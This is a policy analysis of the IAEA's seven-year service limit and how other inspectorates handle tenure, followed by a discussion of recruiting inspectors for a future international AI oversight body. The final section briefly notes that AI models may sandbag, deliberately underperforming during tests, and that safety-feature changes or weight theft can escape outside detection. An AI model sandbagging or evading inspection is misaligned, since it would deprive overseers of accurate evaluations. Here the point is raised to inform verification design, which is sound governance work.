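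These are rough estimates, since recruitment varied from year to year and some of the approvals may have been renewals. But they suggest that someone who reached their seventh year in 2011 had at least an even chance of staying.

The agency had no written policy on how many people could hold long-term appointments. Successive Directors General had followed an informal guideline of at most 40 per cent, and the share had ranged from 35 to 40 per cent. By October 2011 it was almost at that limit, which made it harder to choose between candidates. Interviewees told the Joint Inspection Unit about two equally competent colleagues whom the agency needed and who had both been recommended for long-term appointments. The agency kept one and let the other go without giving convincing reasons.

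The Joint Inspection Unit objected to how the agency chose the exceptions, not to the limit itself. It argued that the choice should meet the same standards of fairness as the original recruitment, since it had much the same effect. It recommended that the Director General apply the criteria strictly and consistently, decide fairly and openly, and document how each decision came about.

Better records would help someone who suspects favouritism, but they would have been less help to the colleague who had to leave, because the obstacle was the ceiling, which was not among the staff rule's criteria. When more people meet the criteria than the ceiling allows, the agency also needs a published way of ranking them. Seven years later, Rockwood and colleagues were still recommending that the agency make its extension criteria transparent, so the problem probably remained.

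Other organisations with a seven-year limit handle exceptions differently. One is the preparatory commission of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), the body in Vienna that monitors the world for nuclear explosions. The Joint Inspection Unit believed that everyone subject to rotation there had to leave, but according to Fauth the commission's rules allowed some people to stay. The table compares the rules as these sources describe them, in 2012 for the IAEA, 2009 for the CTBTO and 2021 for IRENA.

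| Organisation | Ground for staying longer | How the organisation decides |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Continuity in an essential function, or another compelling reason | A panel discusses each case and the Director General decides |
| CTBTO | Essential memory or expertise | It advertises the post and compares the present holder with the job market |
| IRENA | A documented record of performance and a need for continuity | The Director-General may extend once, by up to two years |

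The CTBTO's method usefully tests whether someone is really hard to replace, but it can go wrong. Fauth represented a P3 officer whose post the commission abolished shortly before it was due to be advertised. The commission had already given the same duties to someone it had recruited outside its usual process. The tribunal found bad faith and awarded €30,000 in damages.

### What the 2025 forecast shows

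The IAEA appears not to have published a newer figure for the share of long-term appointments. The closest substitute is a forecast in its 2025 staffing report that 360 of its 1,136 regular Professional staff will leave within seven years, 277 because they reach retirement age and 83 because they already hold a final fixed-term contract.

The 83 people counted as leaving because of the limit are only those whose last contract has already begun, and the other 776 won't necessarily stay. For example, an inspector who joined in March 2025 would normally have to leave by March 2032, which is within the seven-year period, but isn't among the 360 because they don't hold a final contract yet. If the limit had no exceptions, all 1,136 would be gone by June 2032. Recent experience also points to a much higher total than 83, since about 870 people would leave in seven years at the rate of the two years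 to June 2025.

The 277 future retirements don't show how many people have long-term appointments either, because someone who joins at 60 can retire at 65 without reaching the seven-year limit. Many of the 277 have probably served longer than seven years, since the others must have joined in their late fifties or later, but the forecast doesn't separate the two groups.

Judging how strictly the agency applies the limit requires knowing how long final contracts last. If 40 per cent of the staff still have long-term appointments, about 97 of the remaining 680 or so would reach the limit each year, assuming they joined at an even rate and nobody left early. If a final contract lasts one year, as in the promotion case, the 83 people on final contracts would all leave within a year, and the agency would be letting most people go when their time is up. If it lasts two years, only about 42 would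 leave each year, and more than half of the 97 must be staying on or leaving early. The staffing report doesn't give the length, so the forecast fits either possibility.

About 125 people a year left between 2023 and 2025. If retirements ran at the rate the agency now expects, about 40 of them retired each year and about 85, or 7 per cent of the staff, left for other reasons. The equivalent share in 2011 was at most 3.6 per cent. A stricter limit on service could explain the increase, but so could more resignations.

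In 2011 the agency expected 550 of its 950 regular Professional staff, or 58 per cent, to leave within seven years. By 2025 the forecast had fallen to 32 per cent. The earlier forecast may have included people who had not yet reached their final contracts, so the fall does not prove that the agency has relaxed the limit.

The agency will also lose experienced staff to retirement, whatever it decides about rotation. Of the 78 Professional staff who will reach retirement age between 2025 and 2027, 30 work in the Department of Safeguards. Some of them probably joined when inspectors were still exempt from the seven-year limit.

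## What the limit does to expertise and independence

A limit on service determines how many new inspectors the IAEA must find each year and how experienced its inspectors are. Suppose the agency always has 275 inspectors, hires them at an even rate, loses nobody early and lets everyone go after exactly T years. It then needs 275/T recruits a year, and the average inspector has served T/2 years so far. The table compares a strict seven-year limit with 20-year careers.

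| | Everyone leaves after 7 years | Everyone leaves after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits needed per year | 39 | 14 |
| Average service so far | 3.5 years | 10 years |
| Share of total service spent on the introductory course | 7% | 2.5% |
| Inspectors with less than two years' service | 79 | 28 |
| Inspectors with more than five years' service | 79 | 206 |

Some inspectors leave before their term ends. If 5 per cent resigned every year, the agency would need about 47 recruits a year under the seven-year limit, and average service would be 3.3 years. With careers of up to 20 years, it would need about 22 recruits a year, and average service would be 8.4 years. The gap between the two systems is smaller than in the table because some people would leave early even without a limit. The model also leaves out the experience recruits gained before they came to Vienna, which normally includes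 at least five years of relevant work.

### Training and memory

Critics say the limit wastes training. Rockwood and colleagues call a uniform rule potentially counterproductive for jobs like an inspector's, which need expensive training and years of practice. But the extra salary cost is fairly small. At the P3 starting rate, paying trainees during the course costs $2.1 million a year for 39 recruits and $0.7 million for 14. The difference is less than 5 per cent of what 275 inspectors would earn at the same rate, and inspectors who stay longer also move up the pay scale, which could cancel out the saving.

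Experienced colleagues' time is harder to replace. In *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2005), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, examined the IAEA's staffing in the early 2000s. IAEA officials estimated that a new inspector usually took one to two years to become fully capable. A former inspector complained that newcomers had no good system of mentors in the field. Officials at Brookhaven National Laboratory said many of the best instructors were leaving and others were full-time inspectors with less and less time to teach.

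High turnover means more recruits to train and fewer experienced inspectors to train them. In the model, the strict limit leaves two inspectors with more than five years' service for each of the year's recruits, compared with 15 if careers last 20 years.

When people leave, the agency also loses their memory of particular states and sites. The nuclear policy analyst Charles Ferguson argued in *Strengthening Nuclear Safeguards* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2008) that an inspector can need years to learn how a state might hide weapons work. Rockwood and colleagues say much the same of the analysts who study environmental samples and material balances. If everyone left after seven years, nobody in the inspectorate would remember how a plant looked ten years ago, whereas with 20-year careers half of the inspectors could have been there.

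Even long-serving inspectors can remember only part of what the agency needs to know. GAO reports that in late 2004 the IAEA found evidence of undeclared nuclear experiments conducted in Egypt at least 20 years earlier. Under either rule, hardly any of the inspectors who had worked in Egypt at the time would still have been on the staff, so the agency would have had to rely on its files.

The best-known harmful departure is that of an American technician at the agency's Seibersdorf laboratory. According to *Unleashing the Nuclear Watchdog* (Findlay 2012), the agency let the technician go under the rotation policy, although the person's skills were irreplaceable and the US government protested. Findlay adds that such mistakes appear to be rare, because a committee led by the Director General considers each case.

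### Weak performers and the inspectors worth keeping

Supporters of the limit value it as a way to part with weak performers, which the UN Secretariat in New York had long found difficult. The IAEA has had the same trouble. Findlay quotes management consultants who criticised its managers in 2002 for failing to deal with "chronic underperformance". In 2019 Rockwood and colleagues wrote that, by most accounts, the agency still had no culture of documenting good and poor work. They also mention staff who "retire in place", no longer making much effort but keeping a senior post that someone else could fill.

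Yet a limit that applies to everybody does not by itself reduce the share of weak inspectors, because it removes good and weak ones alike. If one recruit in ten is weak and managers never remove the weak ones, one inspector in ten will be weak whether careers last seven years or 20. The limit helps if people get worse with time, as those who retire in place do, or if the agency makes exceptions only for good people.

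The next table shows how the model's results change when exceptions let some inspectors stay until year 20 instead of leaving at the seven-year limit.

| Share of inspectors past year seven | Recruits needed per year | Average service so far | Share of those reaching year seven who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39 | 3.5 years | None |
| 20% | 31 | 5.5 years | 13% |
| 40% | 24 | 7.5 years | 36% |
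| 54% | 18 | 8.9 years | 63% |
| 65% | 14 | 10 years | All |

With 40 per cent of inspectors past year seven, average experience is more than double what it is under a strict limit. To get there, the agency has to keep only about a third of those who reach the limit, and it still has 24 openings a year. If it kept only good inspectors, the share of weak ones would also fall from 10 per cent to 6. But managers would have to know who is good and be willing to write it down, and Rockwood and colleagues found that knowledge and willingness lacking. If managers chose at random, the agency would gain the experience, but 10 per cent of its inspectors would still be weak.

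Most people who have studied the policy recommend some mixture of this kind. The IAEA's external auditor wanted a "more judicious mix" of long-term and fixed-term appointments, with more than 40 per cent of staff on long-term ones, and more dismissals for poor work. Findlay concluded that the agency should keep the rotation policy because it seemed, on balance, to serve it well, but should take more care not to lose essential people. Goldschmidt (2010), a former head of the Department of Safeguards, wanted to give new staff a choice of contract. That would help specialists who won't move to Vienna for only a few years. The choice could also attract people who want a permanent job because they would struggle to find another, so the agency would still need to judge performance.

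### Fresh knowledge, open posts and former staff

According to Findlay, the IAEA held from its early days that a technical body needs a constant flow of new professionals to keep up with its field. This argument is weaker for safeguards than for a field like software, because nuclear technology changes slowly and most reactors run for decades. It is stronger for new types of reactor and for the computer systems that inspectors use. An inspector who left industry 15 years ago may know old plants very well but never have seen the control system of a new one. The agency could also fill that gap by sending experienced inspectors on courses, however, and a recruit from industry doesn't know how to inspect.

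The limit also opens posts to more nationalities. In a resolution that IAEA (2025) cites, the General Conference asks the Director General to use retirements and the rotation policy to recruit, particularly from developing countries and countries with few or no nationals on the staff. With a strict limit, the nationalities on the staff would match those of recent recruits within seven years. With 20-year careers it would take 20, so a country that started producing good candidates today would wait much longer for a fair share of the posts.

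Findlay found the policy popular among developing countries for this reason, and because their nationals are more likely to come home. It often exasperated Western governments. A former US State Department official told Findlay that changing the seven-year rule would be the most important recommendation the book could make. Each group stands to gain from its position, because Western countries have many nuclear specialists and lose less if one stays in Vienna, while a small country may badly need its one trained inspector back.

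Former inspectors who go home form a network. Findlay takes the idea of an "alumni effect" from the political scientists Christer Jönsson and Staffan Bolin, who wrote in 1988 that former IAEA staff in national nuclear bodies strengthened the agency's secretariat in its dealings with the Board. A former inspector in a national accounting office also knows what the agency will ask for, and can correct a faulty report before anyone sends it.

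By a rough calculation, the limit could make this network more than six times as large as it would be with 20-year careers. If inspectors join at 35 and, after leaving, work for national nuclear organisations until they are 65, the seven-year limit would produce about 900 working former inspectors at any time, and 20-year careers about 140. Both numbers are too high, because some people change fields or retire early, but the ratio is probably roughly right.

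The network may not be in the right places. Rockwood and colleagues cite an IAEA finding that at the end of 2017 a quarter of the states with safeguards agreements had no authority or contact point responsible for safeguards. Many of these states have little nuclear industry, so few of their people could have become inspectors. There is also a security risk. Former inspectors must keep the agency's secrets, but they still know how inspectors choose what to check, and that knowledge would be useful to a government with something to hide.

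### Does the limit put good candidates off?

Ferguson wrote that some of the best people in the field were reluctant to accept the IAEA's personnel rules, and Goldschmidt thought the rotation policy and pay structure both had to be reconsidered to attract specialists. Findlay also thinks the limit may deter good candidates, as do Rockwood and colleagues. This is plausible, since a specialist with a secure laboratory job has to give it up for a post that will probably end in middle age. But this evidence is all testimony, and none of them gives a count of candidates who refused a job because of the limit.

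Ferguson cites GAO as having documented the problem. GAO found a serious staffing problem, but the figures and complaints it reports concern causes other than the limit. Of 75 senior inspectors and managers, 38 were due to retire within five years, including several experts in uranium enrichment. GAO names three personnel practices as obstacles: the retirement age, then 62, restrictions on support staff, and slow hiring, which left posts empty for six months on average. In one case, the United States offered the agency an expert in environmental samples, whom it would not hire because the expert was 62. The United States then paid more to employ the same person as a part-time consultant to the agency.

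GAO could hardly have measured the seven-year limit's effect on inspectors, because the IAEA still exempted them in practice at that time, if Rockwood and colleagues are right about when the exemption ended. Yet fewer than 10 per cent of applicants for inspector posts in 2004 were well qualified. Recruitment was therefore difficult before the limit applied to inspectors, and abolishing the limit might not help much.

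GAO reports that, in response to its recommendations, the US State Department pressed for more exceptions to the personnel rules and worked with the IAEA to convene an international panel in 2006 and 2007. The panel made more than 100 recommendations on staffing. Member states agreed to raise the retirement age. GAO's summary of a later report on safeguards lists budget rules, the growth of nuclear power and new types of plant among the factors that constrain the agency.

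No audit or study seems to have compared the IAEA's inspections before and after it applied the limit to inspectors. The agency is best placed to do this, because it knows who carried out each inspection, how long they had served and what they found. It could also ask candidates who turn down an offer why they did so. Participants in the 2008 Brookhaven workshop thought a spouse's career was a bigger obstacle than the limit.

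### The next employer

Part of the disagreement about the limit is over whether it strengthens or weakens inspectors' independence. Findlay explains that the League of Nations and later the UN set up largely permanent civil services to protect officials from government pressure and arbitrary dismissal. An official who can stay until retirement doesn't need a favour from their home government. Rockwood and colleagues likewise warn that strict rotation can undermine efforts to keep inspectors independent of national interests.

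The model assumes an inspector spends the first two years learning the job, the upper end of the estimate in GAO's report, and the last two looking for another, which is a guess. Under a strict seven-year limit, 29 per cent of inspectors would be learning at any time, another 29 per cent would be looking for work, and 43 per cent would be doing neither. With 20-year careers, 80 per cent would be doing neither.

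There seems to be no public case of an IAEA inspector changing a finding to please a future employer, and the team checks on findings would make that hard. The incentive to please one probably matters more in small decisions, such as whether to press a reluctant official for one more document.

Permanent staff depend on governments in other ways. Senior managers told Findlay that they spent inordinate amounts of time dealing with diplomatic missions that wanted jobs for their nationals, and an ambitious permanent official might want a mission's help with a promotion. An inspector who has dealt with the same plant manager for 15 years may also trust that person too much, even without hoping for a job. The UN has moved closer to the IAEA's model, mainly because it found permanent staff hard to dismiss.

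### How other inspectorates limit service

The limit ends both an inspector's work on particular sites and the person's employment, two measures that an inspectorate could adopt separately. Four other bodies combine them differently. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague inspects chemical plants and the destruction of chemical weapons. Euratom safeguards, which the European Commission runs from Luxembourg, cover civilian nuclear material in the European Union. The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) covers those two countries. Resident inspectors of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) check the safety of American reactors.

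| Inspectorate | Limit on service | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Normally seven years in the agency | The inspector leaves or gets a long-term appointment |
| OPCW | Normally seven years in the organisation | The inspector leaves, but may be able to return |
| Euratom | None for permanent officials; some posts are temporary | Officials can stay until they retire |
| ABACC | Inspectors serve one mission at a time | They go back to their national employer |
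| NRC resident inspectors | Ten years at one plant | They move to another site or job |

The OPCW is the closest comparison, and its member states have been loosening the rule for more than a decade. They call the OPCW a "non-career organisation", but in 2014 they decided to let it rehire former inspectors, and they have renewed that permission four times. In a 2017 recommendation, the Executive Council called rehiring "a critical requirement to ensure continuity" in the inspectorate. The OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024), the latest renewal, still describes rehiring as exceptional and interim.

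According to the 2024 decision, 35 inspectors reached the end of their regular tenure in 2023, and 21 of them led inspection teams. Real organisations hire in bursts rather than at the even rate used in the model, so a fixed limit causes a burst of departures seven years after each burst of hiring. The 2023 departures came at a bad time for the OPCW because the Covid-19 pandemic had limited junior inspectors' chances to gain experience.

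In November 2023, a year before the latest renewal, member states also considered a wider change. *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (Gordon and Ward Neiman, 2023) states that the vast majority of delegations would accept modest amendments. But some opposed rehiring former staff in general, fearing that it would further disadvantage under-represented regions. The compromise (OPCW, 2023) allows extensions of up to three years beyond the seventh, for no more than ten posts at a time. The decision acknowledges that the tenure policy "may pose limitations" on the organisation's ability to do its job.

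The objectors later gave way, at least for a trial period. Under OPCW (2025), the Director-General may open some posts to former staff, normally after three years away, for a second and last term of seven years. No more than 20 people may hold such posts at once, and the Executive Council will review the policy in 2027. All this is fairly strong evidence that a strict limit caused trouble, because the same governments that wanted the OPCW to remain a non-career organisation kept needing exceptions, but it doesn't measure how much worse the inspections became.

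Euratom has inspectors who can make a career of the job, but not all of them do. The European Commission employs both permanent officials and non-permanent staff, according to its *Vacancy notice AST Euratom inspector* (2026), and its *Euratom Inspector* (2026) advertises a post for temporary staff. The Commission doesn't appear to publish the share of inspectors with permanent posts. It wants a better balance of nationalities and encourages applicants from under-represented countries, but it reserves no posts for them. Because fewer inspectors leave, that policy will change the mix of nationalities more slowly than the IAEA's can. It may work for the EU because the inspectors' home countries have already accepted a common civil service in many other fields.

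ABACC, which Argentina and Brazil founded in 1991, has a small permanent staff. Its inspectors keep their jobs at institutions in the two countries and work for ABACC when it sends them on missions. Inspectors from each country inspect the other's plants. They can do this for many years and stay up to date through their ordinary work, so ABACC doesn't need a limit on service to bring in fresh knowledge.

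This resembles UNSCOM's arrangement, in which governments kept paying the inspectors they lent, but an Argentine inspector who wants to please an Argentine employer has good reason to inspect Brazil closely. Cross-inspection would fail if the two governments quietly agreed to inspect each other leniently, which is one reason it helps that the IAEA also inspects both countries. The method also needs two states with similar nuclear industries, because a country without one would have nobody to send.

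### Ten years at one American reactor

Resident inspectors work at a single plant every day and usually live nearby, so the NRC worries much more about familiarity than about future employers. It discourages them from social activities that involve plant employees and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with plant staff or contractors (NRC, 2022). Until recently, they had to leave a plant after seven years, but they could stay with the NRC, so the agency kept their general skills and they lost only their position at that site.

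Moving is hard on families, and an older NRC review estimated that resident inspectors lost money when they relocated. The review also listed considerations for deciding when an inspector should move, including whether the plant's performance called for keeping the same person for continuity or sending someone new for a fresh look. Deciding case by case is more sensible than setting a fixed date if managers can judge well, but it gives them more room for favouritism, and a company could lobby to have a strict inspector removed.

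In September 2025 the NRC extended the limit from seven years to ten. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) attributes the change to continued difficulty in filling the posts. In *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (Hanson, 2025), one of the commissioners who approved the change calls the residents the NRC's eyes and ears at the plants. The commission told its staff to assess later whether the change had helped recruitment and retention.

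The NRC has collected information on this trade-off for decades. NRC (1997) cites an instruction to compile data on residents' experience and to discuss how to balance objectivity against continuity. The commission asked for regular updates the following year, and *Resident Inspector Demographics* is one of the annual reports that resulted. *Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment* (NRC, 2025) adds indicators of how well the agency attracts and keeps residents.

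The IAEA publishes nothing comparable about its inspectors. But even the American data cover staffing and don't show whether inspectors find fewer faults in their ninth year at a plant than in their second. The NRC could study that, since it oversees many plants, keeps a record of their faults and has inspectors at every stage of their tours. Until somebody does, the seven-year and ten-year limits are both judgements about when familiarity becomes dangerous, and the need to fill vacancies influenced the ten-year limit.

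### Keeping what leavers know

The IAEA could reduce the damage without changing the limit. Because the limit is fixed, the agency knows most departure dates years ahead and could hire successors early enough to work alongside the people they replace. The NRC does this, typically giving new resident inspectors about three months with the outgoing inspector (NRC 2026).

An overlap would be expensive for the IAEA. A successor would have to start nine months before the predecessor left, to allow six months for the introductory course and three months together. With 39 departures a year, the agency would have about 29 extra people on its payroll at any time, more than a tenth of the inspectorate; with 14, it would have about ten. Findlay reports that, in practice, replacements often arrived months after a post had become vacant, and that recruitment took 25 weeks on average, against a target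 of 18.

Handover files cost much less. An inspector can record the plant's layout, past discrepancies, the operator's explanations and any open questions. Files also outlast any career, which matters in a case like Egypt's. They are less useful for knowledge that people don't realise they have. Few inspectors would write down how loud a pump normally is, but they might notice if it were silent. Shared visits are better for passing on that kind of knowledge. Departing inspectors also have little reason to spend their last months writing a careful file unless a manager asks for it and reads it.

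Country teams spread institutional memory across several people. If a team has seven members and one is replaced each year, somebody always has six years' experience, and a newcomer can ask the others. If all seven joined in the same year, the team would lose all that experience at once when their terms ended. The IAEA's State Evaluation Groups could stagger departures if managers considered departure dates when assigning people.

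A special team for one country can weaken the other teams, though. When the agency prepared to verify the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, it planned to move 18 experienced inspectors to its Iran task force, according to GAO (2016). In the model with a strict limit, only 79 inspectors have more than five years' service, so a team of 18 would take nearly a quarter of them.

Rockwood and colleagues suggest internal rotation as an alternative to making people leave. An inspector could move from one operations division to another after some years, as American resident inspectors move between plants. GAO mentions someone who did roughly this. They worked for the IAEA for 25 years and headed a section in each of its three operations divisions before having to retire. Such a person knows several regions and many kinds of plant, and doesn't stay in one place long enough to become too comfortable. But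 some governments like the limit because it opens posts to newcomers, and internal rotation wouldn't satisfy them because it opens none.

The same study proposes sabbaticals, which the agency could offer or require. An inspector might spend a year at a research laboratory or a fuel plant, learn about new equipment, and return. The agency would gain fresh knowledge without losing an experienced person. It would have to choose the host carefully, because an inspector shouldn't inspect an operator right after spending a year with it.

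Rehiring brings back people who need little training. The OPCW allows it for up to three years, only after a break, and only if no other qualified candidate with relevant experience is available. Rehired inspectors may fill no more than 20 per cent of inspector posts, and the organisation should use them to train others. If the IAEA rehired people on the same terms after seven years' service, the 20 per cent would be 55 inspectors, or about 18 returning each year. Average service would rise only from 3.5 to 4.5 years, compared with 5.5 if the agency gave the same number long-term appointments. Rehiring also depends on former inspectors being willing to interrupt a second career for at most three years' work.

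## Recruiting and training inspectors for an AI oversight body

No international body inspects AI developers yet, but more governments are asking for one. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (the most advanced models) and for a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree by the following year on a framework with independent oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). If a new body advertised for inspectors on 1 January 2027 and followed the IAEA's timetable, its first class would finish training around May 2028.

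### Four kinds of inspection work

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways outsiders can verify and audit. Inspectors would have four main tasks, some much closer to nuclear safeguards work than others.

| Task | Closest safeguards work | Main difference | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account for chips and their use | Nuclear material accounting | An operator can misuse a chip without moving it | Auditors, data-centre technicians |
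| Examine a developer's records and question its staff | Audits, and visits under the Additional Protocol | There are far more records, and many are in code | Investigators, software engineers |
| Check security at data centres | Seals and cameras | A thief can copy a model and leave the original in place | Cybersecurity specialists |
| Test models | Laboratory analysis, loosely | A model may behave differently during a test | Machine-learning researchers |

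Chip accounting is the closest match. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans, has published a draft treaty with detailed rules for it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require governments to register every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and announce transfers 14 days ahead. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction.

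The draft bans training a model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. By its figures, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach that limit, so about 390 would need a month. These chip counts give inspectors a rough equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity. If a data centre declares 100,000 H100s but has secretly moved 390 of them, an inspector who looks for 765 randomly chosen serial numbers has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one chip missing. If only 16 had been moved, the inspector would have to look for about 17,000 to have the same chance.

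The operator could break the rules without moving any chips. If computing speed rose in proportion to the number of chips, all 100,000 could reach the limit in just under three hours, while the IAEA's shortest target time for detecting a loss is a month. Periodic visits can't deal with that, so the draft adds continuous checks, such as cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and reruns of some declared computing jobs to see whether the results match.

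On-site inspection is possible with today's technology but labour-intensive, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five people, if each works 220 eight-hour days a year. A site with one American and one Chinese inspector always on duty would therefore need ten people. A corps the size of the IAEA's could cover 27 sites if its inspectors did no other work.

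Inspectors could learn much from a developer's own records. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary, proposes that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, and could question employees and examine hardware. The commentary compares hiding an unapproved training run from them to taking off in a plane without the air-traffic controller noticing.

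That is plausible for large training runs but less so for small changes. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* (June 2025), Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, gives the example of a company that switches off an important safety feature because it is slowing down the automation of its research. Outsiders may find this very difficult to detect. An inspector would have to know the company well enough to ask the right engineer about it.

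Brundage also wants inspectors to check that nobody is carrying model weights out of data centres on thumb drives. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model. Accounting can't reveal this theft, because copying the weights leaves the original in place. Inspectors have to examine who had access and whether the security controls work, which is more familiar work for a cybersecurity specialist than for a nuclear accountant.

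Of an AI inspector's tasks, testing models has the least in common with nuclear safeguards. Uranium gives off the same gamma rays whether or not an inspector is measuring it, but an AI model may perform below its ability in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Test results also need more interpretation. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) points out that AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, while chemical and nuclear inspectors usually have to determine whether a substance is present. Model testing is the only task that clearly needs people who have recently worked close to the frontier of AI research.

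### What the proposals say about staff

Most proposals for an "IAEA for AI" describe what inspectors should check but say little about the inspectors themselves. Brundage wants "a highly international staff", rigorous processes and professional norms, so that governments trust the findings. In *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, Wasil (2024) notes that the IAEA and the OPCW have employed scientists from around the world, but focuses mainly on how countries enforce agreements. Neither explains how an AI agency would find such scientists. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA verification tools, but recruitment and training are not among them.

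*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal by Robinson for a UN-convened International Artificial Intelligence Agency, which would start by 2028 after negotiations between the United States and China. The paper also warns that industry might capture any such institution. That risk depends heavily on who the institution hires.

Scher and colleagues are more specific about who would send the inspectors. Under their draft, training runs above 10²² operations need written approval from inspectors representing the United States and China, who must be physically present. Sixteen H100s could complete a run of that size in about a week, so inspectors could have a great many to approve. The two countries would also place auditors inside selected organisations, such as former AI research companies. A technical body would coordinate the work, and the members of its Executive Council,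 initially just the United States and China, would fund its regular budget. The articles on inspections don't set qualifications, salaries or training for the inspectors or auditors.

*Article IX*, a related draft that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would take embedded auditors from an international agency rather than from national governments. UNSCOM and UNMOVIC differed in a similar way in Iraq, since UNSCOM relied mainly on inspectors lent by governments while UNMOVIC's were UN employees. An auditor whom Washington sends to a Chinese company has a strong incentive to search thoroughly, but China can dismiss an unwelcome finding as American policy.

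Past arms control agreements give some support to both arrangements. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* covers 99 verification mechanisms from such agreements. In agreements between two parties, 58 of the 61 mechanisms relied on the parties to inspect each other. In agreements with more members, 53 per cent did so, 26 per cent used a body that the treaty had created and 21 per cent used an outside body. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who work with the same data, see strong historical precedent for giving a multilateral AI treaty its own inspectors. There is precedent for this, but slightly more than half of the multilateral mechanisms relied on the parties instead.

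Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge that how to staff an AI inspectorate professionally is still an open question. Negotiators would need at least a rough answer before they signed a treaty, because the number of qualified people determines how much the treaty can promise to verify. It would be unfair to expect a full personnel policy from a first draft, since the IAEA's Statute has one article on staff and the agency worked out most of its employment rules later.

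### Who already works at AI bodies

National AI institutes are the closest existing equivalent to an AI inspectorate. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, provides the most evidence. It has £66 million a year, early access to leading models and more than 100 technical staff, who came from industry, universities and non-profit laboratories. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ.

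A government can therefore hire people from frontier AI developers, at least in the UK, where much of Google DeepMind is based. These hires also seem willing to find fault with the industry they came from. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that the institute had tested more than 30 models, and that its work with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of weaknesses in their protections against biological misuse. But the institute works with the developers as a research partner, and an inspector who could block a product's release would come under more pressure.

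The EU AI Office, which regulates general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, has trouble hiring. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), it had some early recruiting successes but is probably understaffed, doesn't offer competitive salaries, and must follow the European Commission's rigid employment rules. An international agency on the UN pay scale would have much the same problem.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government, doesn't seem to publish its current headcount or a breakdown of where its staff used to work. None of the three bodies appears to publish how many of its staff are on loan from companies or other agencies, a figure that would help people judge its independence.

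The US government's wider Tech Force programme gives industry a more explicit role. *How to Count AIs*, by the legal research institute LawAI, describes a plan to bring mainly early-career technologists into federal agencies for one or two years, with private companies helping to recruit and train them. The paper contrasts the programme's scale with that of an earlier campaign, which hired around 250 people for AI work in about a year. Company training may be fine for someone who builds government websites, but an inspector trained by a developer would be more likely to accept that developer's view of what counts as normal.

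Germany staffed its AI safety institute with existing civil servants from the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Network Agency, and the institute was operating in this form by early August 2026, LawAI reports. These agencies can presumably supply people who know about security and infrastructure faster than people who know how to test a frontier model.

### Would the IAEA's recruitment source work for AI?

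The IAEA can recruit from government laboratories, regulators and state-supervised plants in dozens of countries, but frontier AI has no equivalent pool. Scher and colleagues counted the contributors that six developers each listed for one model. Companies based in the United States listed 2,164 of the 2,708 names, or 80 per cent, and Chinese companies listed the rest. The count leaves out Anthropic and xAI, which don't publish enough detail, so the American share is probably higher.

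By one estimate, leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of whom are critical to frontier development. An inspectorate of 275 recruited only from those 5,000 would take more than one in twenty of them. If it also recruited from the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences, it would need only about one in 250.

Pay makes the smaller group hard to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that senior engineers in frontier AI earn perhaps $500,000 to $3 million a year, at least four times what a new IAEA inspector earns. Paying 275 inspectors $500,000 each would cost $138 million a year, compared with about $29 million at the IAEA's starting rate. If only a quarter of them needed the higher salary, the total would be about $57 million. That is a lot for an international agency but very little compared with the multi-billion-dollar investments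 it would inspect. The main obstacles are a common pay scale that forbids paying some inspectors so much more than others, and the resentment their colleagues may feel.

Some good people will accept lower pay, as AISI's hiring shows. An agency that relied on this would mostly get people with savings or a strong belief that AI is dangerous. People with that belief may make diligent inspectors, but developers would question their neutrality.

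The IAEA's requirement of five years' experience for a P3 inspector would also exclude researchers who entered the field in response to ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, because they have only about four years' experience. Lists of required skills also go out of date quickly. The IAEA's job description for an AI engineer gives GPT-4, BERT and the first generation of open models as examples of useful experience, all of which are old by 2026. A practical test of candidates' current skills would be a better filter than years of experience.

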